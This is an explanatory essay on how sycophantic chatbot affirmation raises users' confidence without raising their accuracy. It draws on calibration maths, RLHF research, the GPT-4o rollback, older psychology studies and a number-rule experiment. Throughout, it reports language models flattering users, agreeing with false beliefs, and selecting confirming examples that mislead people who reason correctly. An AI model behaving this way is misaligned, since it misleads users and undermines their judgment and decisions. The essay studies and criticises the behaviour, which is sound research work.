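# How AI Affirmation Changes People's Confidence and Accuracy

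## Confidence, accuracy and what agreement is worth as evidence

A person asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer or only seem to be, and the chatbot tells them they are right and that films have been getting longer. This reply is an affirmation, a response that supports the user's position by agreeing with it, praising it or listing points in its favour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give such replies, and psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study how they affect users. The main worry is that people become more confident in their views without being right more often.

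The film question comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out that a person who asks whether films are getting *shorter* is also likely to get an affirming answer. Running times are a matter of record, so at most one of these two people is right, but both may leave their conversations more confident.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

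Confidence is how likely a person says their answer or position is to be right. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely the two match. For example, about 80% of the things a well-calibrated person says with 80% confidence are true. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy.

Suppose someone makes 100 judgments and gets 60 right. Before talking to an assistant, they are 65% confident in each judgment, so they are overconfident by 5 percentage points. The assistant affirms them, and they keep all their answers but become 80% confident in each. Their accuracy is still 60%, so they are now overconfident by 20 points.

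The Brier score puts a single number on this. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better and a perfect forecaster scores 0. For the person above:

- before: 0.6 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.65)² = 0.2425
- after: 0.6 × (1 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.80)² = 0.28

Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.25. This person scored slightly better than that before the conversation and worse after it, with the same 60 right answers. If confidence is the same on every judgment, the score is 0.24 plus the square of the overconfidence, so 5 points of overconfidence add only 0.0025, while 20 points add 0.04.

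The assumption of uniform confidence matters a lot. Suppose the assistant's replies had raised the person's confidence to 100% on the 60 right answers but left it at 50% on the 40 wrong ones. Average confidence is still 80%, and average overconfidence is still 20 points. But the Brier score is now 0.10, a large improvement, because the person can tell right answers from wrong ones much better than before. A rise in average confidence therefore does not show whether an assistant is useless or very useful. That depends on whether it affirms right answers more than wrong ones.

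### What overconfidence costs

A worse score matters mainly because people act on their confidence. Suppose acting on a wrong judgment means a loss of 100, and a check that always catches the error means a loss of 25. Someone who is 65% confident sees a 35% chance of error and expects to lose 35 by skipping the check, so they check. At 80% confidence they expect to lose only 20, so they skip it. But the real chance of error is still 40%, so they actually lose 40 on average by skipping the check, 15 more than if they had checked. Over the 100 judgments, they lose 4,000 instead of 2,500.

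The rise in confidence does harm only because it crosses the threshold below which the person would check. With these costs, that threshold is 75%, so a rise from 60% to 74%, or from 80% to 95%, would not have changed what they did. The threshold depends on the stakes. If an error cost 1,000, it would be 97.5%, and the person at 80% would still check. Decision quality, meaning how good the choices made on a belief turn out to be, including the choice whether to check further, therefore needs to be measured separately, because confidence can rise in an experiment without decisions getting worse.

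### When agreement should raise confidence

People should still become more confident when a competent colleague examines a conclusion and agrees with it. How much more confident depends on how often the colleague agrees when the conclusion is right compared with how often they agree when it is wrong. The ratio of the first rate to the second is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the conclusion is right by this ratio gives the updated odds.

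A user who is 60% confident of being right puts the odds at 1.5 to 1. If an adviser agrees in 80% of the cases where the user is right and 30% of the cases where the user is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. Agreement then raises the odds to 4 to 1, which warrants 80% confidence. If the adviser instead agrees in 95% of right cases and 85% of wrong ones, the ratio is about 1.1 and agreement warrants about 63% confidence.

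Counting cases may make this easier to see.

| In 100 cases, 60 of them right | Discriminating adviser (80% / 30%) | Agreeable adviser (95% / 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right user | 48 | 57 |
| Agrees with a wrong user | 12 | 34 |
| User is right, given agreement | 48 of 60 (80%) | 57 of 91 (63%) |
| User is right, given disagreement | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |

A user who mistakes the agreeable adviser for the discriminating one becomes 80% confident when they should be 63% confident, an excess of about 17 points. Even a user who is neither vain nor lazy, and who calculates correctly, can make this error because they are wrong about which adviser they have. A single conversation gives them almost no way to find out, since both advisers' agreement reads the same.

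The bottom row shows that an objection from the agreeable adviser carries nearly as much information as one from the discriminating adviser, but the agreeable adviser objects much less often, 9 times in 100 against 40. If an adviser never objects, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and provides no evidence. The same is true of objections from an adviser who objects to everything, so habitual pushback doesn't solve the problem. Developers seem to be aware of that risk. Anthropic reported in its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" over the previous version, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

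Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 test by Wang and colleagues in which models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when the user plainly stated an opinion. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. In the best case, where a model also agrees with every correct belief, its agreement should raise a user's confidence from 60% to about 70% on average, to 76% with the family that agreed with incorrect beliefs least often, and to 61% with the one that did so most often. These upper limits are rough, because newer models may behave differently and users' own questions will differ from those in the test. They still suggest that raising one's confidence to 80% because a chatbot agreed would have been too large a jump with any of the families tested.

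By Bayes' rule, a calibrated user who knows their adviser's habits gains confidence when the adviser agrees and loses it when the adviser objects, and over many cases the gains and losses cancel. In the discriminating column, the user ends up 80% confident in 60 cases and 30% confident in 40, which averages to 60%, where the user began. So if a group's average confidence rises in an experiment while its accuracy stays the same, either the group was underconfident to begin with, in which case the rise may be an improvement, or its members overestimated how much agreement was worth as evidence.

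### Kinds of affirmation

An assistant can support a user's view in several ways, and they differ in what they give the user to work with.

*Bare agreement* is a plain "yes, you're right" about the films. The user learns only that the assistant agrees, so the agreement's value as evidence depends entirely on the likelihood ratio.

*Praise*, such as "what a sharp observation", is about the person or their work. It is evidence about whether a claim is true only if the assistant praises good observations more than bad ones. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants for feedback on the same arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems, with and without a remark such as "I wrote this" or "I really like this". The feedback tended to be more positive when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative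 when they said they disliked it, so part of the praise reflected the user's attachment to the text rather than its quality.

In a *one-sided argument*, the assistant gives reasons for the user's claim. If the user says films are getting longer, the assistant may explain that streaming services have no cinema schedule to keep. A reason can be far more useful than a "yes" because the user can examine it. But the fact that the assistant gave one is weak evidence for the claim, because it could have argued just as fluently that films are getting shorter, since phones have shortened everyone's attention span.

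*Selected evidence* is the hardest to guard against, because every item in it can be true. The assistant lists five recent films that run past three hours. Some very long films come out every year, so it could make such a list whether the average running time was rising or falling. A user who treats the five as a fair sample will conclude far too much from them. Batista and Griffiths built their experiment around examples selected to fit a person's hypothesis.

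An assistant can also affirm by leaving something out. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, grades responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and places omitting relevant concerns on the agreeable side of neutral.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate users because of what they believe or want, not because they are right. Affirmation also includes telling a user that a correct claim is correct, which is useful. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a shift in the model's answer towards the user, and a resulting loss of quality. The shift can be justified if the user has supplied new information. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) separates this rational updating from sycophancy and still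 finds sycophantic shifts across multiple models. Users mostly cannot see why a model affirmed them, and the effect on their confidence need not depend on the reason.

### Why models trained on human ratings tend to agree

The usual explanation for why assistants agree with users starts with how companies train the assistants. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), then learns from examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). Most commonly, the next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, a second model (the preference model or reward model) learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards responses that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer responses that agree with the user, the assistant will learn to agree.

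Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for that preference in human ratings of AI responses. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each response was, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response the human rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

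The researchers also compiled 266 common misconceptions and tested whether the preference model behind Claude 2 favored responses that agreed with the misconception or responses that corrected it. The sycophantic response won 95% of the time against a short correction that gave no reasons. That figure is weaker evidence of a preference for sycophancy than it seems, because the correction was so bare and the researchers had selected each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the sycophantic response usually lost, though it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

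*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that light training pressure increases agreement with false beliefs if, among the responses the model would already produce, the reward model gives agreeing ones a higher average score than correcting ones. To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

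OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits this mechanism. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that it believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The small group of users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it.

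The explanation still holds in part. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human preferences and measured how much more often people preferred the more validating response than the less validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. The preference was often strongest when the user's claim was valid, so agreement was appropriate. But on invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, favoured validation by 23.4 points, while annotators in the most recent of the three datasets slightly disfavoured it.

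*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the stronger challenge. It reports three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies their developers had published from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These findings may not apply to larger models. Also, larger AI systems that had gone through preference training wrote a good part of the fine-tuning examples, so human ratings may have indirectly influenced the models before their own preference training.

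Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer what looks like the best reconciliation so far. They find two behaviours with different origins. Leaning towards a claim in the question is already present in every base model they tested (a model fresh from pretraining), and a claim from a professor influences these models more than one from an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects, without giving a reason, is largely absent from base models but appears in every model that has gone through later training. It seems that ratings can amplify sycophancy but are not its only source, and perhaps not even the main one. The effect on users is much the same, since all of these routes make an assistant agree more often with people who are wrong.

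That rate depends on the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality. Anthropic also reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. In both cases the company was measuring its own product. If the figures are roughly right, though, a "yes" from the same assistant is probably worth less as evidence on some subjects than on others.

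### Three questions for every case

Experiments on affirmation vary widely in whether they measure changes in confidence, changes in accuracy, or both, and in whether they have a ground truth, meaning an independently known right answer for scoring people's judgments. A headline about "inflated certainty" can be based only on a rise in confidence.

The answer to the third question limits what researchers can learn from the other two. If people become surer about the rule behind a number sequence or the cause of a software fault, researchers can check the correct answer and say whether the added confidence was unearned. But there is no answer to check when people become surer that a tax is unfair, or that they were in the right in a quarrel with a sister, so researchers can't tell whether a rise from 65% to 80% confidence is a mistake or a correction.

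Researchers can sometimes calculate a minimum level of overconfidence without knowing who was right. Suppose the sister also consults an assistant, and each of them ends up 80% confident of having been right. If they can't both be right, their accuracy as a pair is at most 50%, so they are overconfident by at least 30 points on average. This calculation requires data from both sides, and it doesn't show which of them should be less confident.

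## Before AI: discussion, extra information and reasons in favour

Psychologists measured confidence and accuracy separately decades before people could ask a chatbot for its opinion. They tested habits that most people would expect to improve judgment, such as reading more about a case, discussing a decision or asking several advisers. Some of these habits made people more confident but no more accurate.

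### More information about the same case

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, 8 of them practising clinical psychologists, the life story of a real man in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's attitudes and behaviour, and said how likely each of their answers was to be right. The story did not contain the answers, so the judges had to infer them. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

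| Instalment | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A few basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2. Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3. School and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4. Army service and after | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, while confidence rose at every stage and overconfidence more than tripled. The judges also changed fewer answers as they went on, from an average of 13.2 after the second instalment to 8.1 after the fourth. They seem to have formed an impression of the man early and interpreted the later material to fit it, though the figures can't prove that.

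The test was very hard, and an easier one might have produced a gap much smaller than 25 points. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, found that people were overconfident on difficult judgments and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern other researchers had already seen with general-knowledge questions. But Oskamp's judges answered the same 25 questions every time, so their difficulty doesn't explain why the gap grew.

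A more serious weakness is that Oskamp used only one case, and the man may have been unusually hard to judge. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes a 2008 study in which Tsai, Klayman and Hastie asked college football experts to predict the results of games. They found a similar pattern, with extra information raising the experts' confidence even when it did not raise their accuracy.

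### Talking it over

*Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports experiments in which people discussed a decision with others and then made the final choice alone. Some participants predicted the results of sports matches, which have a right answer. Others worked through "risky shift" dilemmas, which ask how large a risk someone should take and have no right answer. Confidence rose after discussion in both kinds of task, but the sports predictions did not become more accurate.

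Heath and Gonzalez tested several implications of what they call the information-collection view, the idea that people become more confident after discussion because they learn something from each other. If people picked up useful information, their predictions should have become more accurate, but they didn't. Their confidence might also have become better at separating right predictions from wrong ones, which psychologists call resolution, but discussion didn't improve that either.

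People who collect information should also change their choice, or at least become less sure of it, when the information goes against it. Heath and Gonzalez found little of this in the dilemmas. Even participants whose discussion partners all disagreed with them often did neither. This counts against Persuasive Arguments Theory, which holds that groups tend to take more extreme positions after discussion because members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. It is hard to see why new arguments would sway people so much towards that side but so little towards the other.

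Heath and Gonzalez proposed *rationale construction* instead. People who discuss a choice have to build a case for it, and having that case makes them more confident. On this account, having someone to explain the choice to matters more than that person's opinion. In their third study, which they describe as a preliminary test, participants worked alone to build a case for their position and still became more confident. This shows that building a case can be enough to raise confidence, but not that it accounts for the whole effect of discussion.

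Added confidence can also affect what people do next. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes research by Minson in which pairs and individuals made estimates and could then revise them after seeing other people's. The pairs lost their initial advantage during revision because they gave too little weight to the outside estimates. Their answers would have been significantly more accurate if they had deferred to those estimates.

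### Reasons for and against

If building a case raises confidence, the effect should depend on which reasons go into it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this with two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, participants answered one set of ten questions in the ordinary way. Before answering another set, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason.

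Listing the reasons cut overconfidence from 9.1 points to 2.8. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, although the rise in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Answering "50%" to every question would score 0.250.

The second experiment compared the effects of supporting and opposing reasons. Two hundred new participants answered 30 questions without writing reasons. For 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote a reason and then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason supporting their answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The table shows each group's results without and with written reasons. The calibration index averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, so lower is better.

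| Reasons written | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect. Koriat and colleagues concluded that this was because people already think of supporting reasons when they judge how likely they are to be right. Contradicting reasons take more effort. Eleven people asked for contradicting reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones and were excluded from the analysis, though the group's improvement remained significant with them included.

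Writing contradicting reasons had a modest effect. The improvement in the calibration index was statistically significant, but the fall in overconfidence, from 7.4 points to 5.2, was not. The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved on the index by the same amount, 0.006, but not significantly, so the difference between the two groups is less clear than it first looks. There is still some evidence that a supporting reason weakens the contradicting one next to it. The contradicting reasons in the mixed group often just qualified the supporting ones, and another 44 people who wrote a reason for each option before choosing showed no improvement.

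The researchers then went back to the first experiment to see which reasons were related to people's confidence. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and at 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one. When people rated the first supporting reason at the maximum of 7, their average confidence was about 90%, and when they rated it below 3, it was under 60%. Part of this correlation may arise because people who already feel sure rate their reasons as stronger. The strength of the opposing reasons made no visible difference to how people's confidence varied between questions, even when they had just written those reasons down.

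An adviser who supplies only supporting reasons adds to the kind of evidence people base their confidence on, and leaves out the opposing reasons that people have trouble thinking of themselves. The experiment did not test the effect of such an adviser, because all the reasons came from the participants. An adviser who repeats a reason the person already had may have no more effect than the instructions to give supporting reasons did, while one who offers new and stronger reasons could have much more.

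The null result for supporting reasons also fits poorly with rationale construction. Heath and Gonzalez found that people became more confident when they built a case alone, but participants in the earlier experiment did not become more confident after writing down a reason for their answer. The tasks may explain the difference, since one sentence about the Sabines is much less than a case for a position, and a trivia question gives people little material for building one.

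### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried a related remedy on beliefs that people hold more strongly than trivia answers. In one of their two experiments, participants judged new evidence on a social issue. People tend to find flaws in studies that go against their side and overlook the same flaws in studies that favour it, so the researchers asked participants to consider whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. In the other experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, which people tend to do by asking questions that invite confirming answers.

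In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than being told to be fair and unbiased did. This is plausible because people find it hard to produce contradicting reasons, and someone who tries to be fair but thinks only of supporting evidence will already feel fair. But Lord and colleagues measured bias in how people evaluated and looked for evidence, not calibration.

Later work is less favourable to such techniques. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* says that methods that make people consider the alternative have had "modest success", which it attributes to lower confidence rather than higher accuracy. Lower confidence still benefits someone who is overconfident, but it does not help them find the right answer.

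Hu and Simmons (2022) asked people to say how likely every possible outcome was before stating their confidence in a prediction. Earlier research suggested that this reduces overconfidence, but in ten studies, mostly contrary to their own expectations, they found that it usually increased it. Estimating how likely the alternatives are therefore seems to differ from arguing for them.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson objected more broadly that much of the overconfidence in general-knowledge quizzes comes from the choice of questions and from statistical artefacts, so it does little to show that people retrieve evidence selectively. A quiz with many misleading questions will make almost anyone look overconfident. This is a good reason not to treat 9 points as a general human constant. The objection is weaker against comparisons between conditions, because Koriat and colleagues matched their question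 sets closely for difficulty.

### Spurious consensus

Asking several people is often safer than relying on one's own reasons, provided the people are independent. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, tested what happens when they aren't. Participants estimated the calories in various foods, stated their confidence, and then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

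On half the trials, the three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half they came from the estimates in that pool closest to the participant's own. According to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a line on the screen explained which method applied. Participants were more accurate after seeing the random estimates, but more confident after seeing those similar to their own.

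Suppose a dish has 300 calories and someone guesses 500. Three random estimates from other people might be 200, 310 and 450, which average 320. If the person moves halfway towards that average, they reach 410 and nearly halve their error. If they instead see the three estimates closest to their own guess, those might be 480, 500 and 520, which leave them at 500. If they had guessed 250, the closest estimates would have been near 250. As long as the pool contains a few people near any sensible guess, this agreement is almost as likely when the guess is wrong as when it is right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

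Opinions can also overlap without anyone selecting them, for instance when the advisers have all read the same article. If *n* advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, a standard formula shows that averaging their opinions is as informative as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.5, three advisers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to just under 2. Correlated advisers also agree more closely than independent ones would, which makes them look more reliable even though they are less informative.

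Yaniv and colleagues proposed that people pay attention to whether opinions agree but neglect how they were sampled. People also tend to undervalue independent opinions that conflict, although conflict is a useful sign that the question is hard. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, Yaniv and colleagues added that their participants had no reason to suspect that the advisers were conspiring. People might be more careful with advisers who have something to gain.

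Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt later pointed out that the similar opinions were closer than the random ones both to each other and to the participant's own estimate. To separate these effects, they added a condition in which the advisers agreed with each other but were far from the participant. Their results supported the original explanation that accuracy depended on whether the advisers were independent. But confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's first estimate, so people seem to have responded more to agreement with their own view than to agreement among the advisers.

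### What this predicts for an affirming machine

Someone who explains a view to a chatbot is already building a case for it. If Heath and Gonzalez are right, that person's confidence may rise before the chatbot replies, and even if the reply is neutral. In an experiment that only compares people before and after a conversation, this rise would look like part of the chatbot's effect. Separating the effect of explaining from the effect of agreement requires a comparison group whose members explain their views just as fully but get no agreement.

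Agreement should then add to the rise, since advice close to a person's own view raised confidence most in the calorie experiments. A chatbot that leans towards the claim in a question gives such advice almost automatically. Asking a second chatbot the same leading question is a poor check if it leans the same way, because the shared question makes the two answers correlated. A warning may not help much either. Participants who saw estimates chosen to resemble their own became more confident even though they could read on the screen that the estimates were chosen that way.

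The effect of supporting reasons is harder to predict. They should have little effect when they repeat what the user had already thought of, and more when they are new. That would be worrying, because an AI can produce a dozen reasons in seconds. Opposing reasons should help somewhat, though a single caveat after a list of supporting points may do as little as it did in 1980.

AI affirmation should leave accuracy mostly unchanged. The calorie estimates were less accurate with similar opinions than with random ones, but this does not mean that similar opinions were worse than no advice. On this evidence, the main harm of an affirming AI would be that users miss corrections they would have received from a more independent source, or would have looked for if they had been less sure.

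## The number-rule experiment: more confidence, fewer discoveries

Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle with a known answer to test the effect of an affirming chatbot. People tried to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers while a chatbot showed them further examples. In one version, the chatbot picked examples to fit the person's latest guess. The researchers also showed mathematically how an unbiased user could end up confident and wrong.

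### Wason's puzzle

The puzzle comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule, which they had to discover. The rule was that the numbers go up. The students made up further sets of three numbers, or triples, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

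Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Many of the others guessed a rule such as "numbers that go up in twos" and tried 8-10-12, then 14-16-18, then 20-22-24. Each time they heard that the triple fitted, but they couldn't learn from this whether their guess was wrong, because any triple that goes up in twos also goes up. To discover the mistake, they had to try a triple that broke their own guess, such as 1-18-23. The average ratio of guess-breaking triples to guess-fitting ones was 1.79 among the six successful students and 0.24 among the 22 who announced a wrong rule.

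The students who were wrong also stopped testing sooner, after 3.7 triples on average, compared with 8.0 for those who were right. Some struggled to abandon their rule. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, was told this was wrong, and later announced the same rule in different words before giving up after 45 minutes.

### When looking for a "yes" is a good test

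Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, named this habit the *positive test strategy*. People who use it check cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Klayman and Ha argued that this differs from avoiding bad news, because the answer can still be no. That can happen only if some cases that fit the guess break the rule. If the guess is "goes up in twos" and the rule is "goes up", every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so no positive test can expose the mistake. But if the rule is "three even numbers", 1-3-5 fits the guess and breaks the rule, so testing it would expose the mistake.

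Positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose a doctor has a theory about who gets a disease that affects 1% of people, and her theory also picks out 1% of people, though not exactly the right ones. The number of healthy people it wrongly picks out then equals the number of patients it misses. But those healthy people are all within the 1%, while the missed patients are scattered among the other 99%. She is therefore 99 times as likely to find an error by examining someone she expects to be ill as by examining someone she expects to be healthy. In general, if the theory and the truth each cover a share *p* of all cases, a positive test finds an error (1 − *p*)/*p* times as often as a negative one.

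This reasoning did not work for Wason's students because their guesses were much narrower than his rule. In a related case, Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) proved in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses* that looking for confirmation is the optimal strategy when each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. Looking for confirmation works when the evidence can contradict the guess, and a chatbot that supplies only examples fitting the user's guess removes that possibility.

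### A user who reasons correctly and is still misled

Batista and Griffiths model a conversation between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly.

1. The user sees some initial data, *d*₀, such as the triple 2-4-6. They give each possible rule *h* a probability, written p(*h*|*d*₀).
2. The user picks one rule, *h\**, and tells the chatbot about it. They pick more probable rules more often, in proportion to their probability.
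3. The chatbot replies with an example, *d*₁. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h\** and draws the example from the world. A sycophantic one draws it from p(*d*|*h\**), the examples one would expect to see if the user were right.
4. The user assumes that the example came from the world and updates their beliefs. The new probability of each rule is proportional to p(*d*₁|*h*) × p(*h*|*d*₀).

With the unbiased chatbot, the user comes to believe the rule that best predicts the data the world produces. If the true rule is among those the user is considering, they will eventually find it.

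With the sycophantic chatbot, the average belief across many users never moves. Averaged over everything the users might guess, the probability that the chatbot shows example *d*₁ is the sum of p(*d*₁|*h\**) × p(*h\**|*d*₀) over all the possible guesses. This is also the denominator of Bayes' rule, the probability that a user already gave to seeing *d*₁. The two cancel:

E[p(*h*|*d*₀, *d*₁)] = Σ p(*d*₁|*h*) × p(*h*|*d*₀) = p(*h*|*d*₀)

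The sum is over all the examples the chatbot might show. The users as a group see each example exactly as often as they expected, so the group learns nothing. The same argument applies to every later example.

Individual users have a very different experience. Someone who proposed the rule *h\** keeps seeing examples drawn from it. Because *h\** predicts those examples better than rival rules do, the person becomes more confident that *h\** is correct.

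A small example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose 100 users each give rule A a probability of 60%, rule B 30% and rule C 10%. Then 60 propose A, 30 propose B and 10 propose C, and their average confidence in the rule they proposed is 46%. After enough sycophantic examples, each user is almost certain of their own rule. The average belief in A is still 60%, because 60 users are now sure of it and 40 have ruled it out. If C is the true rule, the same 10 users are right before and after the conversation.

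These users could have been perfectly calibrated at first. If A is true in 60% of such puzzles, B in 30% and C in 10%, their guesses will be right 46% of the time, which matches their initial confidence. Their only mistake is about where the examples came from, but after the conversation they are nearly 100% confident and still right 46% of the time. The chatbot has made them overconfident by about 54 points.

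### How much one example seems to show

This mistake is large. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, so there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 triples of even numbers. Only 48 of these are three consecutive even numbers in order, from 2-4-6 up to 96-98-100.

Suppose the true rule is "any three even numbers", the user has guessed "consecutive even numbers", and the chatbot shows them 8-10-12. A random draw would produce this triple once in 48 times under the narrow rule and once in 125,000 under the broad one, so the example seems to favour the narrow rule by about 2,600 to 1. A user who had thought the broad rule 100 times more likely would now be 96% confident in the narrow one.

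But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched the guess, it would have shown the same triple under either rule, since both allow it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the example should not change the user's mind. A triple drawn at random from those the true rule allows, such as 40-6-88, would almost certainly have refuted the narrow rule, because only about one in 2,600 of them fits it.

People don't do these calculations while chatting, and they may not treat examples as random draws, but they do seem to take some account of how the examples were chosen. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) showed in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* that people's tendency to generalise further from varied examples than from similar ones depends on whether they assume a helpful agent selected the examples. Someone playing a number game with a chatbot could reasonably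 assume this. A helpful teacher who wanted to convey "any even numbers" would not choose 2-4-6, 8-10-12 and 14-16-18, so a person who trusts the chatbot has good reason to settle on a narrower rule.

Whether people correct for a biased sample may depend on how clearly they understand the way it was selected. In *Some Conditions (Not) Affecting Selection Neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas conjecture that, in simple problems, ambiguity about the selection rule is the key condition for neglecting it. In laboratory tests, people who knew the exact rule allowed for it, while people who were unsure of it extrapolated as if the sample were random. But in the calorie experiments by Yaniv and colleagues, participants became more confident even with the selection method on the screen. Chatbot users usually have no description of the selection method to read.

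### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The rule in their version was that all three numbers must be even. Unlike Wason's students, the participants did not make up their own triples. In each of three rounds, they saw a triple, stated their guess about the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the other two triples.

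The researchers compared five versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their instructions.

| Version | How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed triples from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Showed triples that fitted the rule but broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
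| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% | shown only in a chart |
| Confirming | Showed triples that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | Ran the game, with no instructions about how to choose triples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Each group had about 100 people, so roughly 28 people found the rule in the random group and 6 in the default group. About 94% of the default group finished with a wrong rule, yet the group's average confidence rose. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 points in the disconfirming group. The rise in confidence therefore did not come from people who had solved the puzzle.

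The paper reports only changes in confidence, but these limit what the levels could have been. On a scale of 0 to 100, the random group's confidence fell by 56.8 points on average, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher and finished at 43 or lower. With 29.5% of its members right, the group was overconfident by 14 points at most by the end. It may even have been underconfident. If it started at 80, for instance, it finished at about 23. All the groups had seen only 2-4-6 at the start, so the default group probably started about as high as the random group and finished above 60. Only 6% of its members were right, which would make it overconfident by more than 50 points.

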